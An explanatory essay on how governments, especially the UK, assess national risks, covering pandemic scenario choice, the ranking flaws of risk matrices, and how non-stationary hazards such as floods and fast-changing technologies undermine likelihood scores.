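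The influenza scenario was limited for a different reason. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs in 2011 that the real worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected. Planners considered that "almost unpreparable for", so they used the 1918 Spanish flu, which they thought the health service could reasonably plan for. Hilton objects that a scenario chosen this way mixes the size of a risk with a judgement about what a government can be expected to handle. Such a scenario is sensible for planning, but it becomes a problem when officials put it on a matrix and compare it with others as if it measured the danger. Hilton suspects that other scenarios are too mild as well. The financial crisis in the 2020 register appears to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than the one in other government estimates.

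The two scenarios were so far apart that planners missed the outcomes between them. They assumed that basic contact tracing would contain an emerging disease at around 2,000 cases. For influenza, they assumed that no countermeasures would succeed, so they planned to cope with mass illness and death instead of preventing them. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build a national contact-tracing system. Hallett concludes that the government gave too little thought to the skills, infrastructure and technology that a different kind of pandemic would need.

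Britain's plans failed because the country needed a kind of response that neither scenario called for, which damages the case for generic planning. Scale was not the problem, since the influenza scenario assumed several times as many deaths as Britain had suffered from Covid-19 by early 2021. Planners also missed the effects of the response itself. In an older influenza entry released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they expected staff absence to reach perhaps 20% for two or three weeks at the peak. British GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of a lockdown whose risks no assessment had examined.

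Hallett concludes that after SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable even at pandemic scale, and she calls its absence from the assessments a fundamental error. She rejects several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Such findings are easy to make in hindsight, but some of the evidence predates the pandemic. Hilton cites a 2016 World Economic Forum report that raised the possibility of a SARS-like disease killing tens of millions of people.

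The officials had some grounds for their choices. Experts across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it was rational to include both scenarios. The civil servants Hilton spoke to considered the 2017 estimates reasonable on the evidence of the time. Katharine Hammond told the inquiry that the secretariat she ran, which produced the assessments, did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity helps explain the omission but is a weaker justification for it, because the missing scenario belonged to the risk that officials ranked highest.

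Covid-19 is stronger evidence against relying on one scenario than against the entry tests in general, though Hilton treats it as evidence against the tests. A coronavirus pandemic would surely have passed a threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, because two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged in little more than a decade. Officials left it out because they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. The Cabinet Office had admitted in 2019 that choosing one scenario for a group of risks can "mask cumulative risk", and gave animal disease as its example. The chance of a foot and mouth outbreak may be low while the chance of an outbreak of at least one exotic animal disease is much higher. If ten diseases each had an independent 1% chance of an outbreak over five years, the chance of at least one outbreak would be nearly 10%, enough to move from likelihood score 3 to 4.

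### What changed afterwards

The 2022 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released, replaced influenza with a generic pandemic. Assessors assumed that half the population would fall ill, and that 4% of those with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die, which gives about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. They listed a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. They also raised the likelihood of both a pandemic and a smaller emerging outbreak. The outbreak scenario now had up to 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal, and up to 200,000 contacts to trace. Assessors noted that failure to contain that outbreak could lead to the pandemic.

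These are improvements, but the new pandemic scenario has almost the same toll as the 2019 influenza scenario, despite its more general label. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 entry that the scenario still assumes a respiratory disease, which experts consider the most likely cause, while planning covers five routes of transmission.

Hallett went further and recommended that the UK's governments move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She wanted them to assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and to consider how to prevent an emergency and how it might combine with others. The UK government agreed that it should not rely on one scenario alone and said its guidance already required departments to generate several. But it defended a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the right benchmark for generic capabilities, and the main change it offered was to refer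 to the variations more prominently.

A single benchmark gives hundreds of organisations the same figure to plan for, and planners have to set a limit somewhere, but it can also distract people during a crisis. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says that Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it concentrated on whether the worst case would happen and paid too little attention to what probably would. Additional scenarios would help with his complaint as well as Hilton's, because they would show planners the middle of the range along with more extreme versions.

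In July 2025 the UK Government promised to begin reviewing the methodology late that year, and said that work had started on a pilot that considers capabilities and impact. A year later, the Cabinet Office reported in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the review was still under way and would consider multiple scenarios, with lessons to be implemented from 2027. Health officials have moved faster. The Health Security Risk Assessment has a separate scenario for a pandemic caused by a novel coronavirus, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse.

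In the 2026 register, pandemic planning includes "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from a pathogen not yet identified. The pandemic entry has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%. The UK Government adds that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's 50%. Officials can therefore register a danger without knowing its cause. They can also give it a likelihood, because pandemics as a class have a long history even if this pathogen has none. A technology that could cause a new class of disaster has no such history, so the pandemic entry is only a partial model for registering its risks.

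### Catastrophes missing from other countries' lists

Other countries' assessments have similar omissions. Wilson and his co-author, Matt Boyd, examined five national risk assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that would severely harm people across the world. They read Kohler's comparison of nine European assessments as showing the same. A government may still be working on a risk that is missing from its assessment, and Britain keeps some highly sensitive risks out of its public register. But businesses and local planners rely on the published lists, so they may not prepare for risks that are left out.

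The European Commission's 2010 guidelines recommended that member states consider significant hazards they expect at least once a century, as well as less likely ones where the damage could exceed 0.6% of gross national income. In a £2 trillion economy that is £12 billion, close to where the top British impact score begins. The disclosed British test allows events much rarer than once a century, but its probability threshold doesn't fall as the harm rises. It would leave out a disaster that would kill a million people if its probability were just under 1 in 100,000 a year, even though the expected loss would be nearly ten deaths a year.

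The Commission's approach makes more sense for extreme risks, but it has apparently added few of them to the lists, since the European assessments that Kohler compared leave nearly all of them out. The guidelines are only advice, and not all nine countries belong to the EU. Assessors following the guidelines would also need enough evidence to describe a scenario and estimate its damage, which is difficult for the same catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

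## Ranking errors that matrices produce

Planners use a scenario's cell in the matrix to judge how serious it is compared with the others on the register. If they knew each risk's probability and harm exactly, they could multiply the two and rank the risks by expected loss. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compares matrix ratings with that ranking and finds that matrices often give unequal risks the same rating, sometimes put risks in the wrong order, and under some conditions lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Most of these results are mathematical, so they hold even when assessors put every risk in the correct cell.

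### Range compression

The UK cell for likelihood 4 (5–25% over five years) and impact 4 (201–1,000 deaths) illustrates range compression, in which risks of very different sizes get the same score. A 5% chance of 201 deaths is an expected loss of about 10 deaths over five years, while a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 250, about 25 times as many. If the impact score comes from economic cost, the gap can reach 50-fold, because each cost band with both a lower and an upper limit spans a factor of ten. The cell can also contain one risk that would kill hundreds of people and another that would cause severe public outrage, which have no common unit.

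Cox also asked what share of risk pairs a matrix can rank correctly and unambiguously. The simplest case is a 2×2 matrix with probability and harm each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk is rated high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. High risks have expected losses above 0.25 and low risks below 0.25, so the matrix always ranks a high risk and a low risk correctly. Medium risks have expected losses from almost 0 to 0.5, which overlap with both. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, only one random pair in eight consists of a high risk and a low one. The other pairs are ties or comparisons that the matrix could get wrong. Cox estimates that typical matrices can rank less than 10% of random pairs correctly and unambiguously.

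### Rank reversal

A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one releasing an ounce five times an hour and the other ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the weekly leak would get a higher severity rating because each spill is larger. The weekly leak would rank as a high risk and the frequent leak as a medium one, even though the frequent leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

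The UK bands can produce the same error. Suppose one disaster has a 5% chance of killing 201 people, and a second has a chance just under 5% of killing 1,000. Both have an impact score of 4, but the first has a likelihood score of 4 and the second has a 3. The second disaster therefore ranks lower, even though its expected deaths are almost five times as high, at about 50 against 10.

The UK scales limit these errors. Each extra point on either scale multiplies expected deaths by about five, and risks within a cell can differ by a factor of about 25. If planners add the two scores, cells whose totals differ by one overlap in expected deaths, but cells whose totals differ by two or more almost never do. Twelve cells (likelihoods 2 to 4 and impacts 1 to 4) have upper and lower limits on both scales. For two risks placed at random in those cells, the totals determine the order a little under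 half the time, much better than Cox's figure for typical matrices. When the totals give the wrong order, the error is at most a factor of eight.

These limits disappear at the edges of the grid, where the lowest likelihood band has no minimum and the highest impact band has no maximum. An unprecedented catastrophe would probably belong in one of these edge cells.

### When chance does better

Cox's most damaging result concerns negatively correlated risks, whose likelihood falls as their harm rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many or most settings where people use matrices, partly because risk managers have worked to make the worst events rare.

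The 2×2 matrix shows how the failure happens. Suppose that every risk lies on the line

probability = 0.75 − harm

Suppose probability and harm always add up to 0.75, and a matrix rates a risk medium if either value is above 0.5 and low if neither is. A medium risk then has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so their product is less than 0.125. A low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product is at least 0.125. Every low risk is therefore larger than every medium risk, the reverse of the matrix's ranking. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of two random risks, tossing a coin to break ties, would be right about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss alone. Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless".

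Vatanpour and her co-authors tested the result on 12 real infections that can spread through donated blood. They used Canadian estimates of how common each infection was between 1987 and 1996, and gave each a severity from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The low-risk category held infections whose calculated risks ranged a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. But the matrix did not put any of the 12 in the wrong order, because both medium-risk infections had larger calculated risks than all the low-risk ones.

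Vatanpour and colleagues could produce a wrong order only by inventing hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these invented hazards as medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, but rated TT virus, a very common infection with little effect on health, as low, with a calculated risk of 3. They concluded that people should not abandon matrices wholesale but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them. The test covered only twelve hazards, and the severity figures were judgements, but the result suggests that matrices can be "worse than useless" but usually are not.

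### What consistent colouring requires

Many matrices have colours that mark each cell as low, medium or high priority, usually green, yellow and red. Cox worked out which colour schemes are logically defensible if risk means probability times harm. A blog post that explains the proofs, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, sets out three conditions:

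- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows steadily in both probability and harm can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, at least for red and green.

The third condition covers only the extreme colours because no grid can satisfy it everywhere. Risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve on which probability × harm is constant. Cell boundaries are horizontal or vertical, so these curves always cut across cells.

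Weak consistency alone rules out many designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk would pass through the middle of that edge and into both cells. Some points in the green cell would lie above the curve and some in the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones. The left column and bottom row can't contain red cells either, because they include probabilities or harms down to zero, and therefore risks smaller than some in the green corner. A matrix that satisfies weak consistency therefore needs at least three colours.

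Together, the three conditions require every cell in the left column and bottom row to be green, and they rule out red in the next column and row. A three-colour 4×4 matrix has only one permissible scheme:

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 4** | green | yellow | red | red |
| **Likelihood 3** | green | yellow | red | red |
| **Likelihood 2** | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
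| **Likelihood 1** | green | green | green | green |

The bottom row is a serious problem for unprecedented catastrophes. If the same rule applied to the UK grid, every risk with a five-year likelihood under 0.2% would be green, however much harm it could do. A 0.1% chance of ten million deaths would get the lowest priority, even though its expected loss of 10,000 deaths is far more than that of any flood in the river flooding cell. Cox's proofs assume that harm has a maximum, so a probability near zero always means a small risk. Without a maximum, a bottom-row cell can contain both trivial risks and the largest ones on the register, and no single colour suits both.

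Weather forecasters have the same difficulty in a milder form. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) criticises the UK Met Office for marking some cells in the bottom row, the lowest likelihood, yellow. The likelihood of severe weather always reaches at least that row, so forecasters who took the chart literally would have to keep a yellow warning in force all the time. The paper acknowledges that in practice the Met Office issues a warning only when there is some small positive likelihood of a hazard. A permanent weather warning would be a nuisance, but a government may want permanent attention to a possible catastrophe. The UK's extra planning for risks with an impact of 5 in effect provides it.

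### Matrices in the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and J. Eric Bickel searched a petroleum engineering database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their study in the trade journal JPT. They kept papers from 2000 onwards that both recommended a matrix and showed one, and had 30 left after removing repeated examples. In most of these, the colours were inconsistent, with some red cells containing smaller risks than some yellow ones. They also found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk.

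Engineers often multiply the two scores to rank risks, and Thomas and his co-authors found that the ranking can depend on which end of the scale gets the number 1. Five of the 30 papers gave 1 to the worst category, and the others gave it to the mildest. Suppose one risk scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and another scores 2 and 3. If 5 is the worst score, the products are 5 and 6, so the second risk has priority. If 1 is the worst score, the first risk scores 1 and 5, and the second scores 4 and 3. The products are then 5 and 12, and the first risk has priority because its product is lower. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes a drilling example that Bratvold presented, in which reversing the scale changed the order of a blowout and "severe losses", presumably losses of drilling fluid.

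The UK register avoids this error by publishing the two scores separately, but the boundaries between bands cause problems on any matrix. Thomas and his co-authors varied the width of the categories and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. They also noted that the top category can hide large differences. In one example, every loss above $20 million gets the same score, even a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo blowout.

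Their study is limited evidence about national registers. The team read published examples and did not follow real decisions, so they can't say how often a bad ranking led a company to spend money in the wrong place. Oil IT Journal also reports that they found distorted scales in all of about 1,300 papers, but that claim is doubtful because, according to the JPT summary, none of the 30 papers contained enough figures to calculate the distortion.

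### Rankings that depend on hidden assumptions

Assumptions that planners make before they draw the grid can change the order of risks too. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences. They ranked them by expected deaths while varying four assumptions:

- whether to assess a challenging scenario or the worst case
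- whether to look ahead one year or 50
- whether to discount future harm by 0% or 3% a year
- which decision rule to use for comparing the risks

The ranking changed in seven of their eight analyses.

Changing the time horizon can reverse a ranking. Suppose one disaster has a 50% chance of happening each year and kills 10 people, and another has a 1% chance and kills 100. Over one year, the expected losses are 5 deaths and 1 death. Over 50 years, the frequent disaster is almost certain to happen at least once, and the rare one has a 39% chance. If assessors define likelihood as the chance of at least one event, as the UK does, and multiply it by the deaths per event, they get about 10 deaths for the frequent disaster and 39 for the rare one. The rare disaster now ranks higher, although neither hazard has changed, because this method counts the frequent disaster once when it would happen about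 25 times.

Discounting can also lower the rank of dangers that lie mostly in the future. At 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts as less than a quarter of a death today.

Boyd and Wilson chose their own risks to make the point, so seven out of eight isn't an estimate of how often real registers would change. These assumptions would also affect a ranking made without a matrix, but a matrix makes the problem worse because a reader who sees only a cell can't tell how much its position depends on them. In a summary that Wilson and Boyd posted, risks B, D and F sit close together in the highest-priority area of the chart. A careful reader might notice on a chart with labelled logarithmic axes that D has 20 times the expected deaths of B, but nobody could tell this from coloured cells.

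### How well people read the grid

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether matrices help people understand risks, whatever their mathematical faults, in two randomised online trials with 2,699 members of the British public. The trials used the UK's likelihood bands and hypothetical flood risks.

In the first trial, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which one's likelihood had fallen most. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with the text averaged 7.21, which was not a significant difference. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, averaging 7.75.

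In the second trial, 1,273 people saw scales numbered either 1 to 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. The second set of labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18, by far the largest effect in either trial. The improvement remained when the researchers dropped the questions that people could answer by reading the labels directly.

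The new labels helped readers of text as well as readers of matrices. Among people who had the 1–625 labels and a separate key, those reading text scored 10.91 and those using the standard matrix scored 10.32, so much of the gain came from the numbers rather than the grid. Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong, partly because logarithmic scales are hard to read, even for experts. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales.

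The trials may understate the value of a matrix. Each participant saw only one or two risks at a time, and a grid is probably more useful for an overview of the UK's 87 risks. In the second trial, both kinds of matrix beat text on a broader score that included easy questions about reading off a value. People who had used matrices before also did relatively well with the standard design. But the trials tested only whether people could read a risk's position. Participants had no way to judge whether that position was right, and judging this is the main difficulty with an unprecedented risk.

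### The case for matrices

The strongest arguments for matrices concern how people use them in meetings. Talbot (2017), a risk management practitioner, argues in *What's right with risk matrices?* that they prompt discussion, keep a workshop on track and present a lot of information concisely. In his hypothetical example of a leaking kitchen pipe, the assessors first call an injury unlikely, then find more than seven cases in ten years in the incident reports. They raise the likelihood rating, and they also raise the consequence rating because an injury would lead to an internal investigation. Working through the matrix makes them examine two assumptions they might otherwise have missed.

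Talbot accepts Cox's list of limitations but thinks most of them matter only if people use a matrix in isolation. He says managers should decide what to spend by comparing the costs and benefits of each measure. A leaking pipe may be a low risk but still worth fixing at once because a plumber is cheap. Cox similarly says that categories can't be the basis for allocating resources well. A cell doesn't show how much any measure would reduce the risk or what it would cost.

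Talbot's reply that no tool can consistently compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards is too broad, because multiplying probability by harm compares every pair when both are known. His point is much stronger when they are not known, because a calculation based on guesses may be no more reliable than a matrix based on the same guesses. Even Krisper, who lists 24 problems with matrices and wants to replace them with fully quantitative methods, concedes that a missing risk factor is hard to detect with either approach.

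Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. Talbot quotes him as saying that they are too widespread and convenient for giving them up to be attractive. Thomas argued in his master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), that the problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and impossible to overcome. When industry practitioners told Bratvold, Thomas's co-author on the oil study, that matrices were good for communication, he replied that they lead people to have the wrong conversation.

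Better design removes some errors. Wide, even steps on a logarithmic scale limit how wrong a ranking can be, consistent colours prevent the worst reversals, where a smaller risk is rated red and a larger one green, and better labels make comparisons easier. Clear definitions reduce disagreement between assessors. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and otherwise kills 50. Its impact score on the UK scale is 3 if assessors use the most likely toll, 4 if they use the average of 245, and 5 if they use the worst case. The UK avoids this disagreement by telling all assessors to score a reasonable worst-case scenario.

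Taggart and Wilke show that a redesign can do much more when good probabilities exist. Suppose forecasters give moderate, severe and extreme rainfall a 9% chance each, and a yellow warning requires at least 10% in some category. They would issue no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would trigger a warning. Taggart and Wilke fix this by redefining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecasters then mark one cell in every column and issue the highest warning level among those cells. Other fields could use the same method, but it requires a probability for every level of harm, which weather services have because they run many simulations of each storm.

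### What design cannot fix

Changing a matrix's colours, labels or bands helps little when the likelihood is unknown. Suppose a new technology might cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and informed estimates of its five-year probability range from 0.01% to 10%. The expected loss is then between 10 and 10,000 deaths, and the likelihood score could be anything from 1 to 4. A flood with a 3% chance of killing 500 people has an expected loss of 15 deaths. The new risk could be slightly smaller than the flood or more than 600 times larger, and its place on the grid depends on which estimate the assessors choose.

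The error limits for well-designed scales don't apply here because they assume that each risk is in the right cell. Finer bands would only add more cells where a risk could be wrongly placed. Labels from 1 to 625 might make a risk's position look more exact than it is, a danger that Sutherland and her co-authors acknowledge. If assessors tend to give low likelihoods to the most harmful risks simply because those risks have never happened, their scores will show the negative correlation that leads to Cox's worst results, whether or not the true probabilities are negatively correlated with harm.

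An unknown likelihood would undermine a ranking by expected loss as well as a matrix. But a list of expected losses can show the new risk as a range from 10 to 10,000 deaths, so readers can see how little anyone knows. A standard matrix requires one cell, so assessors must either leave the risk out or enter a guess that looks as reliable as the flood estimate beside it. On one of the UK's individual risk charts, the uncertainty line for this technology would cross four of the five likelihood bands.

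## Hazards whose frequency is changing

A likelihood score can go out of date even if it was correct when assigned. The score covers the next two or five years, but the evidence for it comes from the past, so assessors usually assume stationarity, which means that the rate and size distribution of events stay the same over time. Hydrologists can test this assumption against long flood records, but they disagree about how to replace it.

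### What a 1-in-100-year flood assumes

A 1-in-100-year flood is a flow that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. The 100 years is the return period, T, and the annual probability is 1/T. Faulkner and Warren's guidance for practising hydrologists, *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* (2020), gives the chance of at least one such flood in N years as

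P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

A 100-year flood has a 4.9% chance of occurring at least once in five years, a 22% chance over a 25-year mortgage and a 63% chance over a century. These figures assume the same return period every year, so they hold only if the river's flood frequency isn't changing.

To estimate T, hydrologists take the largest flow in each year of a river's record and fit an extreme-value distribution, a type of curve designed for the largest values in a sample. A common choice is the generalised extreme value distribution. Under it, the probability that a year's largest flow stays below x is

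F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets the size of a typical annual maximum, the scale σ sets how much the maxima vary from year to year, and the shape ξ sets how quickly very large floods become rare. Software finds the values that make the observed record most probable. The 100-year flood is the flow at which F(x) = 0.99. If μ is 100, σ is 30 and ξ is 0.1, the 100-year flood is about 275 cubic metres a second.

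Most of these estimates extrapolate beyond the data. *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates* (Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues, 2023) used 375 river gauges with a median record of 48 years. A 48-year record has a 62% chance of containing no 100-year flood, so the estimated size of that flood depends on the fitted curve.

### Letting the parameters change

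A non-stationary model lets the location and scale depend on other quantities, called covariates:

μ = μ₀ + μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …

log σ = φ₀ + φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be the year, and x₂ the temperature or annual rainfall. Hydrologists usually keep the shape constant because they can't estimate it precisely enough to detect a change.

In the example above, a 20% rise in the location raises the annual chance of a flow of 275 from 1% to 1.5%, so the old 100-year flood becomes a 65-year flood. A 20% rise in the scale raises the chance to 1.9%, which makes it a 53-year flood, although a typical year's largest flow hardly changes. A change in variability can therefore matter more for extremes than a change in the average, and it is easier to miss because the most widely used trend test may not detect it.

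Faulkner and colleagues compared 88 models at each gauge. Models with a physical covariate, most often annual rainfall, fitted best at 97% of gauges, but only 36% also needed a trend over time. Where a non-stationary model fitted best, its estimate of the 100-year flood ranged from about half to nearly seven times the stationary estimate. The median ratio was close to 1, so the choice of model makes little difference on a typical river but a very large difference on a few.

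The choice of flood model matters on some rivers, including the Eden in northern England. In December 2015, Storm Desmond produced a flow of 1,146 cubic metres a second there, the highest in a 53-year record. Faulkner and Warren put the 100-year flood at 969 with a stationary model and at 1,282 with their preferred model, which depends on annual rainfall. The 2015 flood was therefore rarer than a 100-year flood under the stationary model but more common than one under the preferred model. When they let both parameters change with time, the 2015 flood was less unusual for its year than a 1968 flood with a much smaller peak, which they found hard to believe.

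### The argument over stationarity

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that water managers could no longer assume stationarity by default. Stationarity is the idea that nature fluctuates within an "unchanging envelope of variability". Engineers had designed water systems on that idea, and climate change was altering the envelope.

The main objection to models in which a hazard's frequency changes over time is that they can describe the past better and still predict the future worse, because they have more parameters to estimate from the same few decades of data. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* fitted models to the first half of each of 1,250 American flood records and tested them on the second half. Stationary models, which assume no change over time, predicted best overall, and continuing the fitted trend was rarely the best choice. For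 rivers whose catchments had physically changed, for example through human activity, the best approach was to use the trend to update the estimate to the end of the first half and then hold it constant.

Detecting a trend is also hard. *On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States* (Villarini, Serinaldi and colleagues, 2009) tested 50 American records, each at least 100 years long, and concluded that it is easier to announce the end of stationarity than to prove it from flood peaks. *Stationarity is undead* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2015) recommends a non-stationary model only when analysts have identified a well-defined mechanism, and otherwise prefers a stationary model with a full account of its uncertainty. *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) applies a similar rule. If hydrologists know how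 a town grew, they should include its growth in the model, and if they don't, they should treat it as random.

In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) agreed that extra parameters add uncertainty, but argued that missing a real trend is also a serious error when physics gives a reason to expect one. Engineers had long allowed for dams and growing cities with methods they could check on other rivers, but forecasts of climate change cannot be checked on another Earth. They also acknowledged that no one had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

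Both sides want evidence of what is causing a trend before anyone extrapolates it. They disagree mostly about what to do when the cause is clear but the size of its effect is not, as is often the case with a new technology.

Official practice is cautious about non-stationary flood models. In a survey of seven countries reported by Faulkner and colleagues, Switzerland was the only one where practitioners used them before 2020. The US Geological Survey reports in *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) that the federal guideline for American flood estimates has no advice on the subject and that there is little consensus on the best method. When the agency adjusted estimates of the 100-year flood to 2020 conditions in a trial, they mostly rose in Minnesota, Iowa and Illinois and fell in Montana and Wisconsin, so a changing climate does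 not mean larger floods everywhere.

In England, Faulkner and Warren tell hydrologists to consider non-stationary models of the past but not to run them forward into future years. *Climate change allowances, non-stationarity and flood frequency analyses*, by Griffin, Kay and colleagues, describes how engineers instead account for the future by raising the design flow by a preset percentage, which depends on the period, the location and how vulnerable the development is. American officials have similarly separated observed trends from projections for rainfall. Smith (2025) presented slides on Atlas 15, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's next national standard for extreme rainfall, and described a Montana pilot with one volume based on observed trends and another of future projections. The plan for the full release included only the first, present-day volume.

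### What England's flood projections leave out

About 6.3 million properties in England are in areas at risk of flooding, and the number could reach about 8 million by mid-century, according to the Environment Agency's *National assessment of flood and coastal erosion risk in England 2024* (2024). The agency's blog post announcing the results, *Transforming our understanding of flood and coastal erosion risk in England* (2024), describes the method as "today's infrastructure in tomorrow's climate". The 8 million is not a forecast, because it leaves out new buildings and new defences. More houses on floodplains would raise the total and better defences would lower it, as the BBC's *One in four properties at flood risk by 2050* points out.

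Comparing editions can also exaggerate how fast a hazard is growing. The number of properties at risk from surface water rose by 43% from the previous assessment, but the agency attributes almost all of the increase to better data, modelling and technology.

### Trends, shifts and choices

Climate change has a known cause, and even its more dramatic effects build up over decades. The Environment Agency expects extreme sea levels that now occur once a century to occur every year by 2100. If their frequency rose steadily, it would double about every 11 years and increase by about a third within a five-year assessment period. Assessors can handle this change by revising the score from time to time.

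A sudden shift makes most of the record irrelevant at once. A new reservoir upstream, for example, changes the flood rate within a few years, usually downwards. Faulkner and Warren advise hydrologists to ignore the record from before such a change. That works if the later record is long enough, but a recent shift can be hard to recognise. One test in their software can't detect a change in the last ten years of a record. The US Geological Survey also warns that analysts can mistake a sudden change for a gradual trend, or a temporary departure for a lasting one.

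In the third case, the rate depends on what people decide to do. Coastal erosion threatens about 3,500 English properties by 2055 if authorities fund and carry out all their shoreline plans, and up to 32,800 if they do nothing. The ninefold difference comes entirely from decisions that can't be predicted from tide-gauge records. The agency's headline figure for erosion assumes that the planned work happens, while its flood projection assumes no new defences. Both assumptions are reasonable and clearly stated, but a reader who missed them and compared the two totals would be comparing different policies as well as different hazards.

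People may also change the rate in response to the forecast. If officials publish a high probability and the public responds, the disaster may not happen, and the forecast will look like a false alarm. A reassuring forecast can make a disaster more likely by discouraging precautions. Flood forecasts have this effect to some extent. People used England's flood map for planning about 1.5 million times in a year, partly to decide where to build, but the map doesn't affect rainfall. A forecast about a technology can affect both the hazard and the number of people exposed to it, because developers may delay a product, regulators may restrict it, and attackers may learn what to try.

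Risks from new technologies can change slowly, as when a country grows more dependent on data centres, but they mostly change through sudden shifts and human choices. The release of a tool can change what thousands of people are able to do within weeks, and its later risk depends on what its makers, users and regulators do. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and lower the barrier to entry. Even a long record of attacks from before such a tool existed would not show what happens once it is widely available, and a few years without a serious attack after its release would be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

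The guide also attributes some changes in the 2026 register to government efforts to prevent and deter threats. A lower score may therefore mean that a programme is working, and the threat could become more frequent again if planners cut the programme in response.

### A risk that doubles every year

When the annual probability changes, the chance of at least one event in five years depends on each year's probability:

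P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

An accident with a probability of 0.1% this year has a five-year chance of 0.5% if that probability stays constant, which scores 2 for likelihood on the UK scale. If the probability doubles every year, to 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and then 1.6%, the five-year chance is 3.1% and the score is 3. The score is higher even though no accident has happened and this year's probability is the same in both cases.

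The table follows the doubling risk through five annual assessments, with the UK score in brackets.

| Assessment at start of | Probability that year | Five-year chance if that probability stays constant | Five-year chance if doubling continues | Two-year chance if doubling continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% (2) | 3.1% (3) | 0.3% (2) |
| Year 2 | 0.2% | just under 1% (2) | 6.1% (4) | 0.6% (2) |
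| Year 3 | 0.4% | 2.0% (3) | 11.9% (4) | 1.2% (3) |
| Year 4 | 0.8% | 3.9% (3) | 22.9% (4) | 2.4% (3) |
| Year 5 | 1.6% | 7.7% (4) | 42% (5) | 4.7% (3) |

Even with annual updates, assessors who estimate the current probability correctly but assume that it will stay constant always score the risk at least one band too low. Longer gaps between reviews increase the error. If officials give the risk a score of 2 in year 1 and next review it in year 4, the published score is two bands too low by then. The UK government updates its register "at appropriate intervals", and the last three editions came out in 2023, 2025 and 2026. This risk would quadruple in a two-year gap.

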